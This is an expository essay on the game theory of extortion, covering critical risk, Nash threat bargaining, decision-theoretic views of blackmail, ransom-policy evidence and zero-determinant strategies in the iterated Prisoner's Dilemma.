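Suppose Alice is bound to press the button if Bob refuses, and Bob complies with probability p. She gains $1,000 if he complies and loses $500 if he doesn't, so her expected gain is 1,000p − 500(1 − p), which is positive if p is above 1/3. If she isn't bound, her threat isn't credible, just as Ben's wasn't in Chicken.

Bob's calculation depends on the probability q that she would carry out the threat. Paying costs him $1,000 for certain, and refusing costs him $10,000 with probability q. If he considers only this case, he should pay when q is above 1/10. This threshold is the "critical risk", a term from Daniel Ellsberg's work. Ellsberg lectured on coercion in 1959, and *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) sets out the game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then punishes or accepts defeat.

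Changing the demand moves the two thresholds in opposite directions.

| Alice's demand | A binding threat pays her if Bob complies with probability above | Bob should pay if the chance of execution is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 10% |
| $4,750 | 9.5% | 47.5% |
| $9,000 | 5.3% | 90% |

A small demand is hardly worth risking $500 for, even though Bob can easily accept it, while a large one is worth the risk even if he will probably refuse. Alice could also commit to pressing the button only some of the time. If she presses it with probability 11% when Bob refuses to pay $1,000, he should still pay, but a refusal costs her only $55 on average. She then gains on average if he complies more than about 5% of the time.

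Baumann's essay proposes that extortion works well only if three ratios meet certain cut-offs. Alice's possible gain divided by her possible loss must be above 1, and here it is 2. What Bob loses by paying, divided by the extra amount he would lose if she carried out the threat, must be below 1, and here it is 1/9. The harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice must be above 1, and here it is 20. The first two cut-offs correspond to even odds, since Alice then profits if Bob complies half the time, and Bob should pay if there is a 50% chance that she will carry out the threat.

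These are rules of thumb for agents who are unsure of each other. If Alice could predict Bob perfectly, she wouldn't need good odds, because she would make only the demands he would meet and would profit from each one.

### Nash's theory of bargaining with threats

The break-even calculations take Alice's demand as given, but John Nash developed a theory that also determines the payment. *The Bargaining Problem* analysed how two people would share the gains from a deal, and *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the analysis to situations where they can threaten each other.

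The theory has two stages. In the first, each player chooses a threat, which they must carry out if the players don't reach an agreement. The payoffs when both threats are carried out are called the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

If Alice threatens to press the button and Bob has no threat of his own, the disagreement point is $9,500 for her and $0 for him. Suppose Bob pays her x dollars. She ends up with 10,000 + x, which is 500 + x more than she would get without an agreement. He keeps 10,000 − x, which is also his gain, since he would otherwise get nothing. The product (500 + x)(10,000 − x) is largest when its two factors are equal, so x = 4,750. Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250, and each is $5,250 better off than at the disagreement point.

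When both players value money equally at every level of wealth, the payment is half the difference between the harm to the target and the cost to the threatener. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, she would receive $2,500, and if it cost her $10,000, she would receive nothing. This gives some support to Baumann's third ratio, because the payment is positive only when the harm exceeds the cost.

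*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, a failed negotiation costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Nash's formula then gives a payment of $4,250, so the second button saves Bob $500.

Nash's result depends on strong assumptions. *The Bargaining Problem* assumes that both players are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Both players therefore know what they will agree on, so Alice never has to press the button. The threats must also be binding. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to infinitely repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

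The theory has no baseline either. It treats Alice's ability to destroy Bob's money as a bargaining asset, like a skill or a piece of land. Because the players choose their threats first and then always reach an agreement, Bob cannot commit to refusing before Alice decides what to threaten. So $4,750 is one estimate of what the threat is worth against someone willing to bargain over it. Later bargaining theories divide the gains differently.

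### What makes extortion likelier

Threateners benefit most directly from harm they can inflict at little loss to themselves. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes terrorists who capture a journalist and demand $1 million. They lose little by killing her unless the government retaliates. Retaliation works by making the threatener lose more if they carry out the threat. When Bob can retaliate with his own button, Alice's $1,000 demand is worth making only if he complies with probability above 71%, up from 33%. However, Bob would lose $11,000 if both buttons were pressed, so his critical risk falls from 10% to about 9%.

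Extortion also requires something worth taking. If Bob had a doctorate instead of money, Alice couldn't make him give it to her, even if she could erase it.

The threat also has to be credible, and Ellsberg lists four ways to make it so. A threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational, which is easiest if he really is. Alice might also destroy a little of Bob's money at the start to show that she means it. This doesn't work if she can carry out the threat only in the distant future, and it is hard to convince anyone that she would still bother long after the dispute is over.

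Repetition and reputation can help either side. Carrying out a threat makes the threatener's next one more credible, and may earn members of the mafia respect, but it also gives other people a reason not to trade with him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* guesses, without confidence, that the effect on reputation is usually bad for the threatener. For the target, the main effect is that paying invites more demands. If Bob expects that paying $1,000 now will cost him another $4,000 later, his critical risk rises from 10% to 50%.

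Having more threateners can make extortion less profitable but also make it more likely that someone carries out a threat. If ten people had buttons like Alice's and each demanded $1,000, paying them all would cost Bob everything he owns, so he would have nothing to lose by refusing. Suppose instead that Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people. She could threaten them one at a time without much fear of retaliation unless they worked together, in which case each would have less to give her and she would risk retaliation from all ten. Threatening them all at once would give each a reason to refuse and hope that the others pay.

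Poor information makes it more likely that threateners will have to carry out their threats. If Alice thinks Bob will comply with probability 1/2, she expects to gain $250 on average from a binding $1,000 demand. If the true probability is 1/5, she loses $200 on average and destroys his money four times out of five. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* includes critical risk in a model of a nuclear crisis where two sides bargain step by step without full information. But the threatener's ignorance can also protect the target. If Alice doesn't know what Bob values, she can't find the most effective threat, and if she can't check whether he has complied, his compliance is worth less to her.

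### Mistaking one kind of demand for another

A company tells a supplier that it will buy elsewhere unless the price falls by 5%. This is a warning if the company has found a cheaper seller, and a threat if it has no better option. A supplier who treats a warning as a bluff loses a customer it might have kept, and one who takes a threat for a warning gives up 5% unnecessarily. Before answering, the supplier can check rivals' prices to find out whether the company would benefit from leaving. If the supplier refuses and the company leaves, that wouldn't prove it had a better option, because a company may leave at a loss to protect its reputation.

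When two sides accuse each other of extortion, they are probably using different baselines. Firefighters who go on strike and the city that refuses their demands can each say that the other is endangering people. The firefighters compare the strike with the city paying what they ask, and the city compares it with the firefighters working for their present wages. A commenter on the forum post compared the dispute to Chicken, where each driver can regard the other's refusal to swerve as blackmail. A policy of never giving in to blackmail doesn't help, because both sides would apply it and the strike would continue.

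## Choosing how to respond to threats

Bob can respond to a threat like Alice's in three ways. He can judge each threat when it arrives, and pay whenever the chance that she will carry it out is above his critical risk of 10%. He can refuse every threat, or he can refuse each one with a set probability, for instance by rolling a die. Judging each threat gives him the best result available once Alice has made it, but if she can predict him, it also gives her a reason to make it.

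A policy of refusing threats does Bob no harm if it deters the person threatening him. If it doesn't deter her, he has to carry out a refusal that hurts him, and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would do so.

### Three theories and one blackmail letter

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the main decision theories on a case they call mechanical blackmail, in which the target has received a blackmail letter. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that sends the letter and then publishes the information unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees that the target will pay.

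*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes causal decision theory as choosing the action with the best causal effect. Since the program is already running, paying causes a loss of $1,000 and refusing causes a loss of $1,000,000, so a causal decision theorist pays.

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. An agent who has the letter expects to lose $1,000 if it learns that it will pay and $1,000,000 if it learns that it will refuse, so it pays too.

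An agent using functional decision theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. The blackmailer made her prediction by working out what this procedure would do if the agent received a letter. If the procedure refused, she would have foreseen that and never sent one. The agent therefore expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, so it refuses, even after the letter arrives. An agent using updateless decision theory also refuses, because it chooses the policy that looks best before any letter arrives and then keeps to it.

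If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, an agent that would refuse never receives a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. An agent that would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. One that would refuse loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.09%, or $900 on average, so functional decision theory still recommends refusing. This holds even for an agent that has the letter and knows that the prediction was wrong. Above an error rate of 0.1%, the theory recommends paying. (The paper's example of such a rate is 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

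Causal and evidential decision theory agree about this letter but disagree about some other demands for money. In a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, an investing program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program asks it for a smaller sum only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is good evidence that there is no scandal. But paying can't prevent a scandal, so the money is wasted, and the researcher can collect it 99.6% of the time without threatening anyone. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing to pay.

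### Is it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls functional decision theory's advice on blackmail insane. In his example, an indiscretion will ruin you unless you pay a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't give you a useful reputation. Under functional decision theory, the fact that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed is a reason to refuse. Schwarz finds this irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

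The tiny demand makes refusing look absurd, but it also makes functional decision theory less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the theory recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than once in a million times. If the demand is $1,000, the error rate only has to be below one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that refusers end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents one compares. Payers do far better among agents who already have a letter, but refusers may do better over whole lifetimes because they get fewer letters. He accepts that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should care about the lifetime comparison, but even then the result depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish agents for using functional decision theory.

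Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming success only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on the agent's behavior in the problem, not on which theory it uses. They haven't found a formal definition of fairness. Schwarz offers a case that is harder to exclude. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing. So the theory recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist would.

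The theory also has a technical gap, because Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent should work out what would have happened if its decision procedure had given a different answer. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so imagining that it gives a different answer is like imagining that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, including both that the blackmailer would have sent the letter and that she wouldn't have.

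### Becoming an agent that refuses

Much of this dispute makes no difference to someone choosing Bob's policy before Alice decides whether to threaten him. A causal decision theorist would also recognize that a visible, binding commitment to refuse would cause Alice to leave Bob alone. Yudkowsky and Soares note that causal and evidential agents would both pay for the chance to make one. The theories' recommendations differ when Bob has made no such commitment and Alice is predicting what he will do.

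Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), uses this point against the claim that agents who follow theories like functional decision theory will tend to outcompete others. He argues that the advantage comes from others observing an agent's policy and treating the agent better as a result, and that a causal decision theorist can get the same benefit by committing. An agent gains no such benefit from refusing when nobody could have observed or predicted its policy.

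Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. If someone is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than give in, he has good reason to refuse under causal decision theory. Blackmailers who know this will leave him alone, just as they would a functional decision theorist. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about the right things.

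Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a more drastic method, which is to make oneself temporarily irrational. A robber orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one until he does. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may still kill the whole family because they could describe his car. If the man ignores the threat, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he means it. So the man takes a drug that makes him briefly but very obviously irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe. The robber's best course is to leave, and he has less reason to kill a witness who is in no state to note his number plate.

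Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. This conclusion fits Schwarz's view better than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because it allows a good policy to include acts that are irrational in themselves. But the drug in his example works only because the robber notices its effect and still cares about his own interests, and if the robber had taken it too, he might go on shooting.

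### What refusal costs Bob

Suppose Bob keeps meeting people who have buttons like Alice's and demand $1,000. Most are responsive, meaning they know his policy and threaten him only if they expect to profit. A share f are stubborn. They threaten him regardless and press the button if he refuses, perhaps out of spite or because they have misjudged him. He can't tell which kind he is facing.

If Bob always pays, everyone threatens him and he loses $1,000 per meeting. If he always refuses, only the stubborn people threaten him, and he loses an average of f times $10,000 per meeting. So refusing is better only if f is below 1/10.

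He can do better by paying some of the time. Alice profits only if he pays with probability above 1/3, so responsive threateners stay away if he pays slightly less often than that. When a stubborn one threatens him, he loses $1,000 about a third of the time and $10,000 about two thirds of the time, an average of $7,000, so this policy costs him 7,000f per meeting. Always refusing costs more for any f above zero, and always paying costs more if f is below 1/7.

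| Share who threaten regardless | Always pay | Always refuse | Pay just under 1/3 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $200 | $140 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $500 | $350 |
| 12% | $1,000 | $1,200 | $840 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,400 |

To deter a larger demand, Bob must pay less often. If pressing the button costs Alice $500 and Bob pays a third of the time whatever the sum, she can demand $9,000 and gain $2,667 on average. He can deter a demand of d dollars by paying with probability below 500/(500 + d), which is about 5% for $9,000. He therefore needs to know roughly what carrying out the threat would cost her. If it would cost her nothing, any chance of payment makes the threat profitable, so he can deter her only by always refusing. Alice also has to know his rule, but she must not be able to predict the roll of the die, or she would threaten him only when he was going to pay.

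These calculations assume that f is fixed, but Bob's policy may change it. If he could recognise stubborn threateners, he could pay only them, which would cost him just 1,000f. But responsive threateners would then profit by becoming stubborn, and f would rise towards 1. Bob can avoid this by paying every threatener with a probability just under one third, because even stubborn threateners then lose slightly on average.

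### Unfair offers

Yudkowsky has recommended a rule for the ultimatum game that follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the responder thinks an even split of the $10 is fair, and accepts a lower offer of x dollars with probability p. The proposer then expects p(10 − x). To make this less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer, the responder sets p just under 5/(10 − x). She accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time and $1 about 56% of the time.

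A responder who always refuses less than $5 also gives the proposer a reason to offer an even split. But if he offers $4 anyway, she gets nothing, while the randomised rule gets her $3.33 on average. The difference matters when people sincerely disagree about what is fair. Under the randomised rule, a proposer who thinks he deserves $6 because he did more of the work still gets a deal about five times out of six.

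The rule fails if the proposer can make a second offer. He could start with $1, which she accepts 56% of the time, and offer an even split if she refuses. He would average about $7.22 and she would average $2.78. She could reject any better offer made after a refusal, but she would then also turn down offers that people improved for honest reasons, such as finding out that the deal is worth more than they thought.

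A driver in Chicken can also use the rule. If Ann thinks the fair outcome is for both to swerve and get 3 each, and Ben has committed to going straight, she can swerve with probability just under 3/4. Ben gets 4 when she swerves and 0 when they crash, so he expects slightly less than 3 and would have done better to swerve. But if his commitment is already irrevocable when she applies the rule, they crash slightly more than a quarter of the time.

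### When neither side will adapt

Refusal deters Alice only if she adapts her policy to Bob's. DiGiovanni thinks the most important mistake in debates about threats between advanced AI systems is believing that she will. Bob keeps his policy independent of Alice's so that she can't exploit him, and she can keep hers independent of his for the same reason.

The table shows this with two policies for each agent. Bob either refuses everyone or pays only threateners that refusal would not deter. Alice either threatens Bob whatever his policy is, or threatens him only if his policy is to pay threateners that refusal would deter. The numbers are changes in wealth, with Alice's first.

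| | Bob refuses everyone | Bob pays only the undeterrable |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens regardless** | −$500, −$10,000 | +$1,000, −$1,000 |
| **Alice can be deterred** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

The game has two equilibria in which the players don't randomise. In one, Bob refuses everyone and Alice doesn't threaten him. In the other, Alice threatens regardless and Bob pays. Each player does better as the one who doesn't adapt, but if neither adapts, Alice presses the button.

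Agents that follow updateless decision theory can still end up in conflict. Two such agents may each ignore what it learns about the other's demands, because taking it into account would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni points out that this puts them back in a game of Chicken where both choose at once. If each expects the other to back down, neither will, and nothing guarantees that they start with compatible expectations.

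Refusal would be safer if all capable agents reasoned so similarly that one agent's decision to be fair meant the others would be fair too. DiGiovanni doubts that agents will be this similar. They may have to make commitments before they are very capable. Two agents that accept the same decision theory can still describe a situation differently or give weight to different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on the opponent, so agents that have met different opponents may learn different methods.

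Defenders of refusal answer that the target should consider why a threatener is stubborn. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve, because swerving doesn't encourage more boulders. But if Alice has made herself as unresponsive as a boulder because she expects people to swerve, giving in to her encourages others to do the same. The target should therefore treat her like any other threatener, even though she committed herself first. It should also refuse a subordinate she sends with a demand and no authority to negotiate, because she is still the one who profits.

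This is a good reason not to reward manufactured stubbornness, but Bob may still encounter it. If Alice committed herself because she misjudged him, she will still press the button. Bob may also be unable to tell whether she became stubborn in order to exploit people or was always that way. And Alice can make the same argument against Bob, because backing down whenever a target commits to refusing would encourage targets to make that commitment.

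Some differences between the two sides could still favour one of them. Alice can avoid all risk by making no threat, while Bob can't avoid risk once she has made one. Bob also has far more to lose, which makes it easier for Alice to believe that he will give in. DiGiovanni accepts that aggressive demands are usually riskier than fair ones, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand. He expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed. Whether Alice or Bob gives in depends on factors that choosing a good policy for Bob doesn't settle: who can commit first, what each can see of the other's policy, and what each believes about the other before seeing it.

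### When some victims refuse and others pay

A refuser can also suffer because other victims pay. Suppose Alice has a separate button for each of ten people, and each button costs her $500 to press. She is bound to press it for anyone who refuses to pay $1,000, and she can't tell in advance who will. If three refuse, she collects $7,000, spends $1,500 and profits by $5,500, while the three refusers lose everything. She loses money only if at least seven refuse.

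Alice may gain by punishing victims who refuse to pay, even if she isn't bound to do it. If letting one of them off would persuade even one other victim to stop paying, pressing the button costs her $500 but keeps a $1,000 payment she would otherwise lose. Refusing then doesn't protect the victim, because Alice gains by making an example of them.

The forum post *Blackmail, continued* compares blackmail to plea bargaining in the United States. Prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges to get them to plead guilty to a lesser one. For this to work, prosecutors occasionally have to take someone who rejects the deal to trial and obtain a harsh sentence. A defendant who announces that they will never accept a deal may become the one prosecutors choose. The post concludes that even an agent that reasons perfectly about policies must sometimes give in, because the other victims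 don't reason the same way.

Commenters on the post discussed how refusers could protect themselves. Alice might spare refusers she can recognise, but she also has to convince the people who pay that she can tell the difference, or they will conclude that they too can refuse safely. Ten known refusers among a thousand people who pay may therefore be no safer than anyone else. A larger group could compensate members who refuse from a common fund, or pay whichever victims would lose least by refusing. Defendants could overwhelm the courts if they all insisted on a trial, since most cases end in plea bargains. But each defendant would do better by taking a deal while the others held out, so they face something close to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

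### Does refusing ransom deter kidnappers?

Governments' different policies towards terrorists who take hostages provide some empirical evidence about refusal. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions. They modelled kidnappings as varying around an average rate that could jump, and estimated when it jumped and by how much. In 2001–2013, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over 1978–2013, the increase was between 26% and 57%.

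This supports the idea that paying invites more demands, but the study compares countries that chose their own policies, and those that make concessions may also differ in where their citizens travel or which groups operate there. The United States has a policy of making no concessions, yet it had more kidnapping victims than any other country, 84 since 2001. Sandler argued that the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid.

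Research at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, found much less sign of deterrence. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reviews this work, which began in 1972 with detailed case studies of hostage incidents in countries including Argentina, Brazil and Turkey. The researchers found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and whether more kidnappings followed. These were case studies from an early period, so they may have missed an effect of the size that Brandt and colleagues later estimated. The RAND researchers also looked at governments' official policies, whereas Brandt and colleagues looked at what kidnappers obtained, and the two can differ.

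Jenkins gives several reasons why a policy of refusing concessions might not deter kidnappers. Some don't know about the policy, and others don't believe it. The United States secretly sold arms to Iran to help free hostages in Lebanon, and the official policy has never stopped families or companies from paying. When governments rescued hostages, terrorists elsewhere sometimes chose to believe that the rescue was a cover story for a payment. Other kidnappers don't need a concession from the hostage's government. They may want publicity, a shield against military attack, a concession from a different government, or an excuse to kill the hostage and blame the government for refusing.

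Kidnappers like these resemble the stubborn threateners in Bob's calculation, and they seem to be common. If the increases that Brandt and colleagues found were the entire difference between conceding and refusing, 53% to 79% of the kidnappings that happen under a policy of conceding would also happen under a policy of refusing. By Bob's arithmetic, refusing would then be the better policy only if a concession did at least half as much harm as a refusal. This estimate is rough, and conceding does harm beyond the loss of the ransom. Ransoms can fund further attacks, and releasing prisoners undermines the courts, so a government may have good reason to refuse even if its policy deters few kidnappers.

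According to Jenkins, kidnapping seems to decline most where the authorities catch kidnappers, punish them severely and break up their groups. This makes kidnapping riskier whether or not anyone pays a ransom. It also works on people who have never heard of the government's policy, because kidnappers in prison can't take more hostages.

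## Checking whether an adaptive agent can be extorted in repeated play

When the same two players repeat a game many times, one can extort the other without making a demand that the other could refuse. The extorter only has to respond to each round in a way that makes cooperation the other player's best choice, while keeping most of the gains for itself. An agent that learns the best reply to its opponent's strategy will then learn to cooperate on those unequal terms.

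In repeated games, extortion means using a strategy that secures a fixed, larger share of the gains whatever the other player does. A player's gain is its average payoff minus what it would get if both always defected. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that such strategies exist. William Press found the first examples by accident, he recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. His search program kept crashing because it relied on a player's strategy always affecting its own score. He showed the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general solution a day later.

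### Extortion with a memory of one round

Suppose Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Alice looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the final column.

| Last round | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Alice's gain minus 3 times Bob's | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
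| Only Alice cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These probabilities make Alice's average gain exactly three times Bob's. To see why, we can count her move as 1 when she cooperates and 0 when she defects. After mutual cooperation, her move goes from 1 to an expected 11/13, a change of −4/26. If only she cooperated, it goes from 1 to an expected 1/2, a change of −13/26. If only Bob cooperated, it rises from 0 to an expected 7/26, and after mutual defection it stays at 0. In every row, the change is the fourth column divided by 26.

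Over a long game these changes average zero, because her rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, which means Alice gains three times as much as Bob.

This argument doesn't depend on Bob's strategy. Press and Dyson prove the result by setting a determinant (a number calculated from a square grid of other numbers) to zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies. They also prove that Bob can't escape the relation by remembering more rounds than Alice does, or by changing his strategy on every move. He can only choose where on the line the two scores fall.

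| Bob's strategy | How often Alice cooperates | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Never, in the long run | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat (copy Alice's last move) | Never, in the long run | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate half the time at random | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Always cooperating is Bob's best reply. It gets him 0.91 more than mutual defection, while Alice gets 2.73 more. If he adjusts his strategy in small steps and keeps whatever raises his score, he will probably end up always cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5, starting from a Bob who always defected. In every run he ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 to Alice's 3.94, though they didn't prove that this always happens.

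Alice can choose a larger factor, but Bob then has less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows, her best possible score approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, which he could get by defecting.

Other zero-determinant strategies fix Bob's score at any level from 1 to 3. If Alice's four probabilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, he averages 2 whatever he does. She can't fix her own score this way. Press pointed out that two players who both know this could make an enforceable treaty. Each would set the other's score to 3 and lower it for a while if the other cheated. Neither could gain by cheating, because the other would control its score.

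### Refusing an extortioner

Press and Dyson say that a player has a "theory of mind" if it understands that its opponent has a strategy and might change it. They argue that if Bob has one, he is playing an ultimatum game in which Alice has proposed an unfair split, and he can accept it or defect until she offers a better one. Refusing lowers his payoff by 0.91 per round and hers by 2.73. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing won't get him a better offer.

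Bob had the same problem with stubborn threateners, and similar remedies apply. He can refuse Alice's terms by playing tit for tat. Both players then end up with 1, but he still earns 3 with a partner who cooperates. He could also adapt the randomised rule for unfair offers, cooperating as often as he can while keeping Alice's average below the 3 she would get from fair play. He would then average about 1.67 even if she never changed her strategy.

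### Winning every match and dying out

Press and Dyson called an opponent who only improves his own score "evolutionary". In the Edge discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who helped to found evolutionary game theory, objected that such a player adapts but doesn't evolve. Evolution happens in a population. As a successful strategy spreads, it meets more copies of itself, and extortioners do badly against each other because if each must gain three times as much as the other, both must gain nothing.

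*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) illustrates the difference between winning matches and spreading through a population. It pairs the strategy that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2 with Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

| | Against the score-setter | Against Pavlov |
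|---|---|---|
| **Score-setter's average** | 2 | 2.45 |
| **Pavlov's average** | 2 | 3 |

The score-setter beats Pavlov by 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov scores as much against score-setters as they score against each other, and it scores more against other Pavlov players than score-setters do. Pavlov's average is therefore higher in any mixture of the two, and it drives the score-setter to extinction however rare Pavlov is at the start. Simulations with 1,024 agents gave much the same result.

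Adami and Hintze then let the strategies mutate. The score-setter evolved into other strategies, even ones it could beat without mutation, because mutation usually changes the exact probabilities that make it work.

An extorting strategy can do better if it recognises its own kind. Adami and Hintze considered score-setters that carry a tag and cooperate with anyone who shares it. These score-setters displace agents that always defect once they make up more than 20% of the population. If their rivals can also recognise and cooperate with each other, that threshold rises to 69%. Rivals could also copy the tag, so the advantage may not last.

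Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, found that extortion fails in evolving populations unless they are very small. Evolution favoured generous strategies, which link the two players' scores so that the generous player bears more of the loss when play falls short of mutual cooperation.

In an earlier tournament run by Stewart and Plotkin, an extortionate strategy won many matches but had a low total score, while a generous one scored highly despite winning few. Strategies in these population models spread according to their scores, so the tournament fits better with evolution rewarding cooperation than with evolution rewarding defection, which is what Dyson took it to show.

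Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion's prospects improve significantly if the two players come from separate populations. A host species, for example, could extort the microbes that live inside it. Hosts play against microbes and not against other hosts, so they never suffer from each other's extortion. Extortioners also need to change their strategies more slowly than their opponents do, because the side that adapts less gets more, as in Chicken.

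### People against extorting programs

People can suspect exploitation and refuse to go along with it. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 first-year biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, which were strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, strongly generous or mildly generous. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Payoffs per round were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents.

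The strong extortioner used a factor of 3, like Alice. It earned 19.2 cents a round while its opponents earned about 13, but it would have earned 37 if they had cooperated fully. The strong generous program earned 23.7 cents a round, and its opponents earned about 28. So the extortioners earned more than the people they played but less than the generous programs did.

Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners and 68% against generous programs, although both kinds gave them similar financial reasons to cooperate. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 facing a generous program. When a student cooperated ten percentage points less often, the strong extortioner lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents. More than half of the students said concern for equality had affected their decisions. But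 60 rounds may also have been too few for them to learn how a randomising opponent behaves.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations with 256 students in China. They used the strong extortionate and strong generous programs, varied the length of the game, and told only half the students that they were playing a program.

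| Rounds | Did students know they faced a program? | Program with the higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

In the last condition, the extortioner averaged 2.94 on the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale and the generous program averaged 2.26. Students facing the extortioner cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the final 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than the 3 it would have got from mutual cooperation. When students didn't know they faced a program, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over the 500 rounds.

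This fits Press and Dyson's account, because punishing a fixed program is pointless. The students may also have cared less about unfair treatment by a machine, and the experiment doesn't separate the two reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large firm or a state institution with rigid policies may look much like a machine to the people who deal with it.

People also try to extort each other, but D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that they succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

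Unequal power also helps extortion. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position behaved extortionately. These 13 earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while the other 16 stronger players earned 22.1. Players chose whether to extort, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Two learning agents that try to extort each other

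Software agents that learn by trial and error resemble Press and Dyson's adaptive Bob. In "opponent shaping", one agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what another agent learns. In one approach, the shaping agent calculates the other agent's next learning step, which requires knowing the other agent's learning rule. In another, the shaping agent learns slowly, so that it can observe the effects of its behaviour over many of the other agent's updates.

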